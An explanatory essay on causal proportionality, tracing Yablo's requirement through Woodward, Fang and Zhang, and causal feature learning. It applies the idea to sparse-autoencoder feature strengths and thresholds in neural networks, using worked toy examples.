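# Applying causal proportionality to graded activations in neural networks

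## What does proportionality require, and why do graded activations pose a problem for it?

Proportionality requires a causal claim to include enough detail about the cause to account for the effect, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo developed the idea in the early 1990s while working on how mental states can cause behaviour when brain states already seem sufficient to cause it. Philosophers of science have since used it to guide how finely they describe causes of any kind. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same sort of choice. Every internal state of a network is a number or a list of numbers, and a researcher explaining an output must decide whether to cite the exact number, a range it falls in, or only that it is not zero.

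### Yablo's definitions

The usual example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at things of any shade of red and to ignore every other colour. Someone shows her a scarlet chip and she pecks. The chip is scarlet, red and coloured. Which of these properties caused the peck?

Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*, because to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way. The labels are relative, since red is itself a determinate of colour. Quantities follow the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example of mass, a determinable whose determinates are the exact mass values.

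Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, builds the requirement out of a comparison between two candidate causes. One candidate *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. Applied to determinables and determinates, this gives two conditions:

- A cause is *required* by the effect if none of its determinables screens it off. Nothing less specific would have done.
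- A cause is *enough* for the effect if it screens off all of its determinates. Nothing more specific was needed.

A cause that meets both conditions is *proportional* to the effect.

Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, applies the test to all three descriptions of Sophie's chip (scarlet, red and coloured). If the chip had been red without being scarlet (crimson, say), Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not required. Coloured is not enough, because a chip that was coloured without being red might have been blue, and Sophie would not have pecked at it. Red is both required and enough, since Sophie would have pecked at a chip of any other shade of red but not at one of a different colour.

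The case that Yablo cared about has the same structure. A headache makes someone wince, and the brain state underlying the headache guarantees the wince by itself, so the pain can seem to play no causal role. But suppose the person would still have winced if slightly different neural activity had produced the same pain. Then the pain screens off the exact brain state, and Yablo concludes that the pain is the better candidate for the cause. The full neural description is true but includes detail that the wince did not depend on.

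Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply proportionality, and Yablo's own writings support two readings. The principle in his mind-body paper has the form "c causes e only if", which reads as a condition that every cause has to meet. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* attributes this view to Yablo. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the theories, calls the attribution mistaken. It cites his 1992 remark that, of two candidate causes, "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred", and his 2003 remark that proportionality has to be "traded off against naturalness".

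The milder reading is much easier to defend. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but any other lethal poison would have killed him too, so hemlock was not required. On the strict reading, drinking hemlock therefore did not cause his death, which few people will accept. Touborg points out that even "drinking poison" could give way to "doing something fatal", which is more general still and gives almost no information about what happened. Naturalness limits this. Roughly, a candidate should pick out a reasonably unified kind of thing, so being very abstract or listing unrelated alternatives counts against a description even if it fits the effect perfectly. Touborg's own remedy is to keep the strict condition but compare a cause only with the rivals that are relevant in the context. On either view, someone has to decide which descriptions are serious candidates before applying the test.

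### From properties to variables

Yablo's definitions use properties that a thing has or lacks, but scientists usually state causal claims in terms of variables. A *causal variable* has a set of possible values and takes exactly one of them in any given case. The colour of the chip is one variable, and whether Sophie pecks is another.

On the philosopher James Woodward's account, a variable X is a cause of a variable Y if some intervention on X would change the value of Y, or the probabilities of its values. An *intervention* sets X from outside so that any change in Y comes about only through the change in X. Swapping Sophie's scarlet chip for a green one counts as an intervention on colour, provided the swap does not also startle the bird. If it startles her and she stops pecking, the experimenter cannot tell whether the change of colour made her stop.

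Woodward also changes the role of proportionality, making it one guide among several for choosing variables. A causal claim that ignores it may still be true but explain less well. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* adopts this view, which is more useful for neural networks because the practical question there is which variable to use.

Turning a property into a variable looks trivial. Let the variable be 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The catch lies in the 0. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* illustrates it with an example of Woodward's, a platform that holds anything up to 1000 kg and collapses under anything heavier. A weight of 1600 kg lands on it and it collapses. Here are four variables that one could use for the cause:

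| Variable | Values | How it fits the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 1: more than 1000 kg; 0: not more than 1000 kg | Each value goes with one outcome |
| Exactly 1600 kg | 1: 1600 kg; 0: any other weight | The 0 covers 800 kg, which the platform holds, and 1500 kg, which it does not |
| Two sample weights | 1: 1600 kg; 0: 800 kg | Right for both weights, and silent about all others |
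| Exact weight | Every positive number of kilograms | Right throughout, with endless distinctions that make no difference |

In the second row, "The weight was 1600 kg" is a good description of what happened but a poor two-valued variable. Setting it to 0 has no single result, because the result depends on which other weight the experimenter picks. Choosing a two-valued variable therefore involves choosing what its 0 covers as well as what its 1 covers.

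### Activations, features and feature strength

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer. An *activation* is a number, or a vector (an ordered list) of numbers, that the network computes at an internal point for a given input. In a language model, a network that continues a text, one vector may have thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers often call each entry a neuron.

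Single neurons are hard to cite as causes because they often respond to several unrelated things, even though they are easy to list and change. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so that no single label would be right. One explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons. It can still represent them all by giving each its own *direction* in the space of activations, that is, a particular weighted mixture of neurons. As Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, these directions overlap, so each neuron carries some information about many properties.

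From here on, a *feature* is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation. Its *feature strength* is a number measuring how strongly it is active on a given input.

Researchers don't start with a list of the directions, and there are infinitely many to try. They often look for candidates by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network, on the activations of the first. The SAE's *encoder* takes an activation vector and computes a score for every feature in a large dictionary, which usually has many more features than the vector has entries. In the basic design, it then sets negative scores to zero, and the resulting scores are the feature strengths. The *decoder* approximates the original vector by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the products, along with a constant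 vector.

Training pushes the SAE towards two goals that conflict. The rebuilt vector should be close to the original, and only a few features should be active on any one input. In symbols, with *a* for the activation vector, *â* for the rebuilt one and *f* for the feature strengths (none of them negative), the basic SAE minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ · (sum of all the strengths in *f*)

on average over many inputs. The number λ fixes how heavily the second goal weighs. This second term is what makes the autoencoder *sparse*, because it puts a price on every bit of strength, and a feature that does little for the rebuilding is cheaper to leave at zero.

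A toy case shows where the strengths come from. Let the activation vector have just two entries, and let one feature have the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score this feature the encoder multiplies the first entry by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, adds the products and subtracts 1. Three inputs might then give the following:

| Activation vector | Score | Feature strength | What the decoder adds for this feature |
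|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | −0.24 | 0 | nothing |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| (5, 5) | 6 | 6 | (3.6, 4.8) |

Suppose the feature stands for France. The first input might be a recipe for rice, the second a text that mentions wine in passing, and the third a question about Paris. On the first input the feature is off. On the other two it is on, but its contribution to the third is fifteen times as large as its contribution to the second. Is 0.4 a faint trace of France, or is it noise that the encoder failed to remove? The number alone cannot settle that. (Some SAEs, among them those with the JumpReLU activation function, set small positive scores to zero as well.)

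A large activation strength also does not prove that the feature causes anything. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and their training objectives do not include the network's eventual output. Mueller and colleagues therefore class SAEs as correlational tools whose findings need a causal test.

That test is an intervention in Woodward's sense, as Millière and Buckner explicitly note. Networks are unusually well suited to it because an experimenter can overwrite any internal number and let the rest of the computation run. In one of their examples, a model reads "The capital of France is" and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then reads "The capital of Germany is", and partway through, the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to name the capital. Researchers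 call this replacement an *interchange intervention*.

The size of an effect is some measure of the output on an ordinary run, such as the probability of "Paris", minus the same measure under the intervention. The result depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the original activation. Mueller and colleagues list several options in use, including the value from an input with a different answer, an average over many inputs, and zero. The same problem arose with the platform. Lowering a feature from 6 to 0 is a different intervention from lowering it to 0.4, and the two may have different results.

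### The problem

Say that the France feature has strength 6.02 on some input. Then at least three descriptions of this one state are true:

- the feature is active;
- its strength is above 4;
- its strength is 6.02.

Each is more specific than the one before, just as red is more specific than coloured and scarlet more specific than red. Yablo's test sometimes identifies which one is proportional. Suppose the model answers "Paris" when, and only when, the strength is above 4. Then "active" is not enough, since a feature with a strength of 0.4 is active but doesn't produce "Paris". The exact value is not required, since a strength of 5 would also have produced "Paris". "Above 4" is therefore proportional, as red is in Sophie's case.

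Sophie is an easy case, though, because her pecking switches on and off at the edge of red. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and that probability may rise gradually as the feature gets stronger. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.10 at strength 0, 0.12 at strength 0.4, 0.55 at strength 4 and 0.80 at strength 6.02, with a smooth rise in between. Which strengths are enough then depends on what we count as the effect. If the effect is that "Paris" had a probability of exactly 0.80, only the exact strength is enough. If the effect is that "Paris" was more likely than not, a range of strengths is enough. If the effect is that the model, picking at random according to its probabilities, printed "Paris", there may be no definite answer to whether it would still have done so at strength 5. Yablo's definitions assume that an effect either occurs or doesn't.

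The test is also vague about the cause. To apply it, we have to judge what would have happened if the strength had been above 4 but not 6.02. That strength could be 6.01, where the probability of "Paris" is almost the same, or 4.1, where it is far lower. Sophie would peck whichever other red replaced scarlet, but when the effect varies smoothly with strength, the result of the test can depend on which value we choose.

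"Above 4" describes this input's activation, but a variable also needs a value for inputs whose activation is 4 or lower. A two-valued variable assigns 0 to all of them, which groups strengths of 0 and 3.9 together, although in the imagined model they lead to quite different probabilities. An ordinal variable with a few ranked levels, such as off, weak and strong, would separate them. So would a continuous variable, which distinguishes every strength, even 6.02 from 6.03. Yablo's definitions rank descriptions of a single state by how well they fit a single effect, and they don't determine which of these kinds of variable to use.

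## How can the requirement be extended from present-or-absent properties to real numbers?

Yablo's definitions depend on whether an effect would still have occurred if the cause had been slightly different. When an effect has only a probability of occurring, one can ask instead whether that probability would have stayed the same. Wei Fang and Jiji Zhang use this second question to redefine proportionality in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*. Their definition covers variables of every kind, including those whose values are real numbers. Its one rule is that two values of a cause belong together if setting the cause to either of them gives the effect the same probabilities.

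### Yablo's conditions with probabilities

The definitions use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which p(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y takes the value y when someone sets X to x from outside. Let z be the strength of the France feature and Y the word the model prints. In the invented figures above, p(Y = "Paris" | do(z = 4)) is 0.55 and p(Y = "Paris" | do(z = 6.02)) is 0.80.

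Fang and Zhang then restate Yablo's terms:

- A value is a *coarse-graining* of a finer value if having the finer one guarantees having the coarser one. A strength of 6.02 is bound to be above 4, so "above 4" is a coarse-graining of 6.02.
- A coarse value *screens off* a finer one from an effect if the effect has the same probability whichever of the two someone sets.
- A value is *enough for* an effect if it screens off every finer value.

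An experimenter who sets a strength to "above 4" can pick any strength above 4, and the probability of "Paris" may depend on which one they pick. Fang and Zhang therefore treat p(Y | do(above 4)) as the set of probabilities given by all strengths above 4. If these probabilities are all the same, the set has one member, and "above 4" has what they call a *determinate intervention effect*.

A range of strengths has a determinate effect exactly when it is enough for that effect. The most specific values within "above 4" are single strengths, each with exactly one probability of "Paris". "Above 4" can screen them all off only if they share that probability, in which case every narrower range has it too. So when the probability rises smoothly with strength, "above 4" is not enough for "Paris". Both 6.01 and 4.1 count as replacements for 6.02, so no one has to decide which is fairer.

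*Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) uses total cholesterol as an example of a variable too coarse to have a determinate effect on heart disease. Total cholesterol, once considered a risk factor, is the sum of the cholesterol in two kinds of particle, LDL and HDL. Suppose that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Then a diet that lowers total cholesterol may help or harm, depending on which of the two it lowers, and trials of such diets can contradict one another.

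The requirement extends easily from single values to whole variables. A variable is enough for an effect variable if each of its values is enough for each value of the effect. It is *proportional* if it is enough and no coarser variable is. This means that the 0 of a two-valued variable must be enough, just as the 1 must. In the platform example, "exactly 1600 kg" failed because its 0 was not enough.

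"Coarser" also needs a definition for variables. Fang and Zhang call one variable coarser than another if every value of the finer variable guarantees some value of the coarser one, and every value of the coarser one has at least one finer value under it. The wording is meant to answer an objection from the philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall, who pointed out that a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan predicts Sophie's pecking as perfectly as red and not-red does. Experiments on networks often use variables of that sort, when they compare a feature at its usual strength, say 6, with the same feature at 0. Suppose that the model's answer switches at 4. The two-valued variable {0, 6} is enough for the answer. But 6 falls under "above 4" and 0 under "not above 4", so the variable that divides all strengths at 4 is coarser, and it is enough too. Hence {0, 6} is not proportional. (A variable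 with the values 6 and 8 would not count as a finer version of the division at 4, because neither value falls under "not above 4".)

Proportionality depends on which possibilities someone has chosen in advance. Franklin-Hall asked why, if broader causes are better, we should not prefer the cause "shown red food or tickled", supposing that Sophie also pecks when tickled. Fang and Zhang accept that this variable would be more proportional if tickling were among the possibilities, but reply that only the colour varies in the usual story. For a feature, someone must similarly choose the range of strengths. If a model's response is flat from 4 to 10 but drops at 50, a strength that no ordinary text produces, it has one step over the ordinary range and two over the wider one.

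### Merging values that have the same effects

Researchers in machine learning had reached much the same definition by another route. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, wanted to find out what it is in an image that causes a behaviour. Images consist of huge numbers of pixels, and a single pixel rarely makes a sensible cause. So they sort whole images into classes, and two images share a class exactly when changing the picture to one or to the other gives the behaviour the same probability. For any cause X and effect Y, the rule is:

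x₁ and x₂ belong together if and only if p(Y | do(x₁)) = p(Y | do(x₂)).

Here p(Y | do(x)) is the full list of probabilities, one for each value of Y. The approach is called *causal feature learning*, though its "features" are functions of the raw measurements and need not be directions in activation space.

Fang and Zhang apply the rule to Sophie. They describe colour by its hue, an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Sophie pecks with probability 1 when shown any red hue and with probability 0 when shown any other. The rule therefore reduces the continuum of angles to two classes, red and not-red. It derives these classes only from the bird's responses, without using the word "red".

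The "do" in the rule matters because a property can predict a behaviour without causing it. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, a horizontal bar in an image makes some behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely, and the same factor puts vertical bars into images. Both kinds of bar therefore predict the behaviour, and someone who only observes will sort the images by both. Editing the images shows that adding a vertical bar doesn't affect the behaviour, so a causal sorting uses horizontal bars only. A feature in a network can be confounded in the same way. Texts on which the France feature is strong probably contain other cues for "Paris" as well, so the response should be measured by setting z while leaving the input unchanged.

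The core of the argument for the rule requires neither a discrete nor a finite space. Chalupka and colleagues assumed a discrete space of images and left continuous behaviours aside, and Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, assume finite spaces for simplicity. If a variable is enough for the effect, all the strengths under one of its values must have the same effect, so they all lie within one of the rule's classes. The variable therefore either matches the rule's classes or divides them further. This makes the rule's classes the one coarsest variable that is enough, however many strengths there are.

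The infinite case is harder for methods that learn the classes from observation alone, because the theorems behind them were proved for discrete variables. Those methods matter less for a neural network, where experimenters can intervene as often as they like.

*Information bottleneck* methods compress a variable while preserving its information about another variable. The causal version instead preserves control over the effect. According to *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), when this version must keep full control and may use exactly one value per class, it produces the same variable as causal feature learning.

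### How the response function determines the variable

The *response function* gives the effect, or its probability, for each strength to which someone sets the feature. The rule puts all strengths with the same response into one class. On a graph of the function, these are the strengths at which a horizontal line meets the curve.

| Response function | Example | What merges | Proportional variable |
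|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.1 up to z = 4, then 0.9 | All strengths up to 4; all strengths above 4 | Two values |
| Staircase | 0.1 up to z = 1, 0.4 up to z = 4, then 0.9 | All strengths on the same stair | One value per stair, here three |
| Strictly rising curve | Every increase in z raises the probability | Nothing | As many values as z has |
| ReLU | 0 for scores up to 0, then the score itself | All scores of 0 or less | One value for "off" and one for each positive score |
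| Rise and fall | 0.9 between z = 2 and z = 6, otherwise 0.1 | Strengths below 2 with strengths above 6 | Two values, one of them in two pieces |

The proportional variable is binary because the table has a single step, and strengths on the same side of that step have equal effects. The size of the step doesn't matter. Here it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 rather than from 0 to 1, and the variable would still have two values if the step went from 0.50 to 0.51.

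On a strictly rising curve, the larger of two strengths always gives the higher probability, so no two strengths can share a class. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, call the resulting classification trivial because each state is alone in its class. Chalupka gives the familiar example of temperature, which is much coarser than the full list of speeds and masses of the particles in a gas but still has uncountably many values. As with the step, steepness doesn't matter: a curve that rises from 0.500 to 0.501 keeps every strength apart, just as one that rises from 0 to 1 does. The strict rule counts even such tiny differences, and whether one may ignore them is a separate question.

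Basic SAEs use ReLU (rectified linear unit) to turn negative scores into zeros. In the ReLU row of the table, the cause is the score before that step (the pre-activation) and the effect is the feature strength. Scores of −3 and −0.2 belong to the same class because both give a strength of 0, while scores of 0.4 and 6 belong to different classes because they give different strengths. The proportional variable is therefore a hybrid, with one class for all scores of zero or below and a separate class for each positive score. If a response is flat at both ends and rises in between, the variable also has a single class for all scores in the upper flat range.

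Later stages of the network can merge more values, but they can't separate values that the ReLU has merged, as long as the score affects them only through the feature strength. If the model's answer changes when the strength exceeds 4, the proportional variable for the answer has only two values, "score above 4" and "score 4 or less", even though the ReLU gives scores of 0.4 and 3 different strengths.

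With a response that rises and falls, a class can consist of ranges that lie far from each other. If the curve is a smooth hump with its peak at 4 and the same shape on both sides, then 3 merges with 5, and 2 merges with 6. The proportional variable is then the distance from 4, which is continuous but is not the strength. Chalupka has a colour example in an imaginary study of how hue affects the electrical activity of the skin. There "red" means a hue from 0 to 90 degrees or from 270 to 360. On a ruler those are two separate stretches. On a colour wheel they join up, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same hue. The rule gives the same class either way, since it depends on sameness of effect and not on nearness. (Whether a class in scattered pieces makes a good cause is disputed.)

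The response function also depends on what else varies. In Chalupka and colleagues' formula, the probability after an intervention is an average over the hidden factors that also influence the behaviour. A researcher who tests a feature on many inputs takes a similar average. Suppose the model prints "Paris" when the feature's strength is above 3 on half of the inputs, and above 5 on the other half. On each input, the probability of "Paris" changes once, from 0 to 1. The average over all the inputs changes twice. It is 0 up to a strength of 3, 0.5 from there up to 5, and 1 above 5. The proportional variable therefore has two values for any one input, but three for the whole collection.

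### The answer or its probability

The choice of effect can change the result just as much as the shape of the curve. Suppose that a model answers a question with yes or no, and that the strength z of one feature fixes the probability of "yes":

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − 4)))

This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. It gives the following values:

| Strength z | P(yes) | More likely answer |
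|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | 0.27 | no |
| 5 | 0.73 | yes |
| 8 | 0.98 | yes |

The effect can be defined as the more likely answer, which the model prints if it is set to always choose the most likely word. The answer is "yes" at every strength above 4 and "no" at every strength of 4 or below, assuming the software prints "no" when the two answers tie at exactly 4. Strengths with the same effect, such as 5 and 8, merge into one value, so the proportional variable is binary.

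Now suppose the effect is the probability P(yes) itself. It is 0.73 at strength 5 and 0.98 at strength 8, so the proportional variable must distinguish these strengths. It must also distinguish any other two, because the strength can be recovered from the probability by z = 4 + ln(P(yes) / P(no)). The proportional variable is therefore continuous, although only the effect has changed and the network is the same.

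Suppose the model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, and the effect is the answer it prints. The proportional variable is again continuous, even though the effect has only two values, because the rule compares probabilities. In a thousand runs, the model would print "yes" about 731 times at strength 5 and about 982 times at strength 8. A yes-or-no effect calls for a yes-or-no cause only if the probability of "yes" takes no more than two values.

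The proportional variable can also have more than two values without being continuous. If we sort the probability into three bands (below 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.95, and above 0.95), the variable has three values, with cuts at strengths of about 1.06 and 6.94. Huang and colleagues use bands like these, called *bins*, to extend causal feature learning to continuous effects. They merge two values of the cause if each bin of the effect has the same probability under both. They mention several ways to place the bins, such as giving them equal widths or equal numbers of cases.

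Binning does not always merge different strengths. It does in this example because the strength fixes the probability exactly, so each strength lands in one bin for certain. Suppose instead that the effect equals z plus normally distributed noise, and the two bins are "above 4" and "not above 4". The probability that the effect lands in the upper bin still rises with every increase in z, so no two values of z merge.

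A coarser effect never requires a finer cause. If two strengths give every fine outcome the same probability, they also give any group of those outcomes the same probability. Strengths that merge for the fine effect therefore also merge for the coarse one, and more strengths may merge with them. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) uses this to build a hierarchy of *subsidiary* variables, in which coarser effects go with coarser causes. We can describe the same feature at several levels without contradiction, as long as we specify the effect for each description.

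Eberhardt and colleagues argue that proportionality does not also select the effect. They propose a mirror image of the rule, in which one starts with a cause and chooses the most specific effect for which that cause is enough. Suppose the only candidate effects are the more likely answer and its probability. The mirror rule then selects the answer if the cause is the division at 4, and the probability if the cause is the exact strength. So it tends to keep cause and effect at a similar level of detail. It doesn't help a researcher who has chosen neither a cause nor an effect. Where to begin then depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's usual answer or how readily that answer would change.

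### Order and spacing

The rule sorts strengths into classes but does not rank them. For Chalupka and colleagues, the cause of a behaviour is any variable whose values correspond one to one with the classes. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), the values of the coarse variable are the classes themselves. Three classes of strength could be labelled 0, 1 and 2, or 2, 0 and 1, or with the names of three colours, and each labelling would be equally proportional. An ordinal variable also needs a ranking, which has to come from something other than the rule.

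One source is the effect. In the staircase above, the three stairs have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and it is natural to call them off, weak and strong. This works smoothly when the effect has two outcomes, because a single number then describes each class. With three outcomes it can fail. Suppose that the model may answer yes, no or unsure:

| Class | P(yes) | P(no) | P(unsure) |
|---|---|---|---|
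| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The classes rank A, B, C by how much they favour "yes" but A, C, B by how much they discourage "no", so someone has to decide which outcome the scale is about.

Activations can also be ranked by strength, from smallest to largest. This ranking matches the order of their effects as long as the response never falls as the feature gets stronger. It doesn't match if the response rises and then falls, because a very strong feature may then have the same effect as a very weak one.

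The same problem arises with spacing. On the logistic curve, going from 4 to 5 raises P(yes) from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 7 to 8 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98. Equal steps in strength are therefore unequal steps in probability, but they are equal steps in the *log-odds*, the logarithm of P(yes) / P(no), which here is z − 4. The strength, the probability and the log-odds correspond one to one, and all three are proportional variables for the probability of "yes". But a strength of 8 is twice a strength of 4, while the log-odds at those points are 4 and 0. So whether a feature was "twice as active" depends on the choice of scale, which proportionality does not determine.

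Even calling the variable "continuous" goes slightly beyond the rule. When no strengths merge, the rule puts each one in its own class but doesn't specify that 6.02 is close to 6.03. A variable that scrambled the strengths one to one would therefore also pass the test. Nobody would use it, because the law connecting it to the effect would be impractical to write down. That is a good reason to keep the ordinary scale, but it rests on simplicity or naturalness, the kind of consideration Yablo weighed against proportionality.

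### Whether the exact strength is still a cause

Even if the proportional variable for the more likely answer is "above 4 or not", the exact strength is also a cause, at least on Fang and Zhang's definition. They call a variable a *determinate cause* of an effect if it is enough for the effect and at least two of its values give the effect different probabilities. They prove that every refinement of a determinate cause is also a determinate cause, and the exact strength is a refinement of "above 4 or not".

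The proof takes the division at 4 as the coarse variable and the exact strength as the finer one. Every exact strength is either above 4 or not above 4 and has the single effect that goes with that category, so the exact strength is enough to determine the answer. Strengths on opposite sides of the division, such as 3 and 8, lead to different answers, so the exact strength also makes a difference. The same reasoning holds for the two-valued variable {0, 6} and for a ten-level variable that has a cut at 4.

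A determinate cause stays determinate when its values are split more finely, but merging values can make it indeterminate. For example, the exact strength is a determinate cause of the answer that the model prints when it picks at random. The division at 4 is not, because strengths of 5 and 8 fall on the same side of it and have different effects.

Fang and Zhang also use this asymmetry to argue for preferring the proportional variable. The statement that the division at 4 is a determinate cause of the more likely answer implies the corresponding statement about the exact strength, about {0, 6} and about every other refinement, but none of those statements implies it. The coarse statement is more informative because it rules out any further differences among the strengths above 4, or among those below.

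The exact strength is a cause, but not every difference in strength matters. The model favoured "yes" because the strength was 8 rather than 3, but not because it was 8 rather than 5. Fang and Zhang have a second theorem for such contrasts. If "above 4 rather than not" explains the answer, then so does any particular strength above 4 rather than any particular strength of 4 or below. The theorem does not extend to two strengths on the same side of 4.

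Eberhardt and colleagues add a practical reason for counting over-specific causes as causes. Someone who can show Sophie scarlet food and wants to know what will happen should be told that she will peck. The strict reading of Yablo would rule that answer out. An experimenter who sets a feature to exactly 8 is in the same position, because the setting produces the network's answer even though it is more specific than that answer requires.

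## Should the threshold be part of the cause or part of the law?

An explanation can cite an exact value and still make clear which differences matter, as long as it states the cut-off elsewhere. Hitchcock illustrates this in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* with a picture hook that supports up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound framed picture on it, and the picture falls off the wall. On the strict reading of Yablo, the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, and it is false that it fell because it weighed 32 pounds.

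Hitchcock thinks that the exact weight is a perfectly good cause, as long as the explanation also contains a law. In a format that he and Woodward proposed in 2003, it goes like this:

- W = 32, where W is the weight in pounds.
- F = g(W), where F is 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it stays up. The function g gives 1 for every weight above 20 and 0 for every other weight.
- Therefore F = 1.

The statement about W reports what happened on this occasion. The function g covers what would happen if someone set the weight to any other value, and it contains the 20-pound limit. The alternative is to build the limit into the variable. Let W* be 1 if the picture weighs more than 20 pounds and 0 if it doesn't. The cause is then W* = 1, and the law shrinks to F = W*. A feature whose effect switches at a strength of 4 allows the same choice:

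| | Threshold in the cause | Threshold in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | It weighed more than 20 pounds, and any such picture falls | It weighed 32 pounds, and pictures above 20 pounds fall |
| Feature | Its strength was above 4, and any such strength gives "Paris" | Its strength was 6.02, and strengths above 4 give "Paris" |

Both versions give the right result for every weight, so a standard based only on accuracy and completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Hitchcock suspects that philosophers overlooked the version with a separate law because they expected the description of the cause to convey both what happened and how the effect depends on it. Sentences of the form "C caused E" have no separate place for the law.

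Hitchcock prefers W because it is more portable. The owner of the picture may also want to know what it will cost to ship, whether one person can lift it, and whether a hook that supports 40 pounds would hold it. W, the weight in pounds, helps with all of these questions, while W* doesn't help with any of them because he constructed it for one hook. For example, a picture that weighs more than 20 pounds might weigh 32, which the stronger hook would hold, or 45, which it would not. With W, one only has to change the limit in g from 20 to 40 to account for the stronger hook.

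The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose further training raises the feature strength at which the answer switches, moving it from 4 to 5, without changing how the feature responds to text. The recorded strengths are still usable and only the law needs correcting, but a record of which inputs were "above 4" no longer determines the answer.

### What Woodward thinks proportionality still decides

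Woodward replied beneath Hitchcock's essay and agreed with much of it. He had already made a similar point about Sophie in *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018), where he imagines a variable with a separate value for every shade and a function that assigns pecking to all the red shades and no pecking to the rest. Together, the variable and function capture how her pecking depends on colour just as well as "red" does. The strongest objection to them is that they are less economical. On his view, proportionality therefore "can license the use of coarse-grained variables" but doesn't require it.

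Knowing when an explanation can leave out detail is still useful. The pressure of a dilute gas depends almost entirely on other large-scale quantities, such as its temperature and volume, so an explanation of the pressure can omit the positions and speeds of the molecules. Woodward calls the relation that permits this *conditional irrelevance*. A fine-grained variable is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given a coarse one, if intervening on it can change the effect, but never does while the coarse variable stays fixed. If an answer switches when a feature's strength passes 4, for example, the exact strength is conditionally irrelevant to the answer, given whether it is above 4. Raising the strength from 5 to 8 changes neither whether it is above 4 nor the answer.

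Woodward adds that separating cause from law doesn't make the choice of detail go away. Hitchcock's own variable shows why. A weight of 32 pounds is already a summary, which leaves out how the weight is spread over the frame. A feature strength is a summary too. The toy encoder described earlier gives the activation vector (1, 1) a score of 0.4, and it gives (0, 1.75) the same score. Whoever cites "0.4" as the cause has assumed that the difference between these vectors doesn't matter to the effect. Moving the threshold into the law leaves that assumption untested. (Kinney and Lombrozo discuss this choice of detail, which they call the grain problem, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*.)

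### Features with several effects

Woodward accepts that several effects together may call for a finer variable than any one of them alone. Both he and Hitchcock credit this point to a 2014 article by Hoffmann-Kolss. In Woodward's version, the picture falls if it weighs more than 20 pounds, and he can't lift it if it weighs more than 50. A variable with a single cut at 20 pounds omits whether the picture weighs more than 50, which determines whether he can lift it.

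A network feature often serves as input to more than one later component. Suppose that component A is on whenever the strength is above 4, and that component B is on only when the strength is above 3 but not above 7:

| Strength | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | off | off |
| above 3, up to 4 | off | on |
| above 4, up to 7 | on | on |
| above 7 | on | off |

A two-valued variable is enough for either component alone. But no two rows of the table are alike, so the coarsest variable that is enough for both components has four values. Mathematicians call it the *common refinement* of the two smaller variables, because it groups two strengths together only if both of the smaller variables do. If the components respond probabilistically, one must also check how their responses are correlated. For example, two strengths might each turn A on half the time and B on half the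 time, but A and B might always come on together at one strength and never together at the other.

Each new component with its own cut-off can add a range. But if the list of effects includes a component whose output rises steadily with the strength, no two strengths can be merged, however many of the other components have simple cut-offs.

In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's exact activation strength always has an effect, because the decoder adds a different vector for each strength. A researcher who wants to trace the feature's influence from one step to the next therefore needs the exact strength, even if the final answer depends only on whether the strength passes a single threshold. To explain only the final answer, it is enough to know whether the strength passed that threshold.

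There are two objections to defining a separate two-valued variable for each component instead. Hitchcock thinks a single weight variable makes more sense than several, each fitted to one effect. And under Woodward's rules for choosing variables, two variables are fully distinct only if every combination of their values is logically possible. "Above 4" and "above 7" fail this test, because any strength above 7 is also above 4. A diagram showing them as separate causes would suggest that an experimenter could set each one independently, when the network contains only one number to set.

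Woodward concludes that proportionality is probably best applied to groups of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time. Temperature, pressure and volume form such a group, since the same level of detail is enough to explain each of them in terms of the others. If every effect of interest switched at a feature strength of 4, the feature would belong to a similar group, and "above 4" would be a good variable for explaining all of those effects. If the cut-off matters to only one component, it is better to keep the strength as the cause and put the cut-off in the law for that component.

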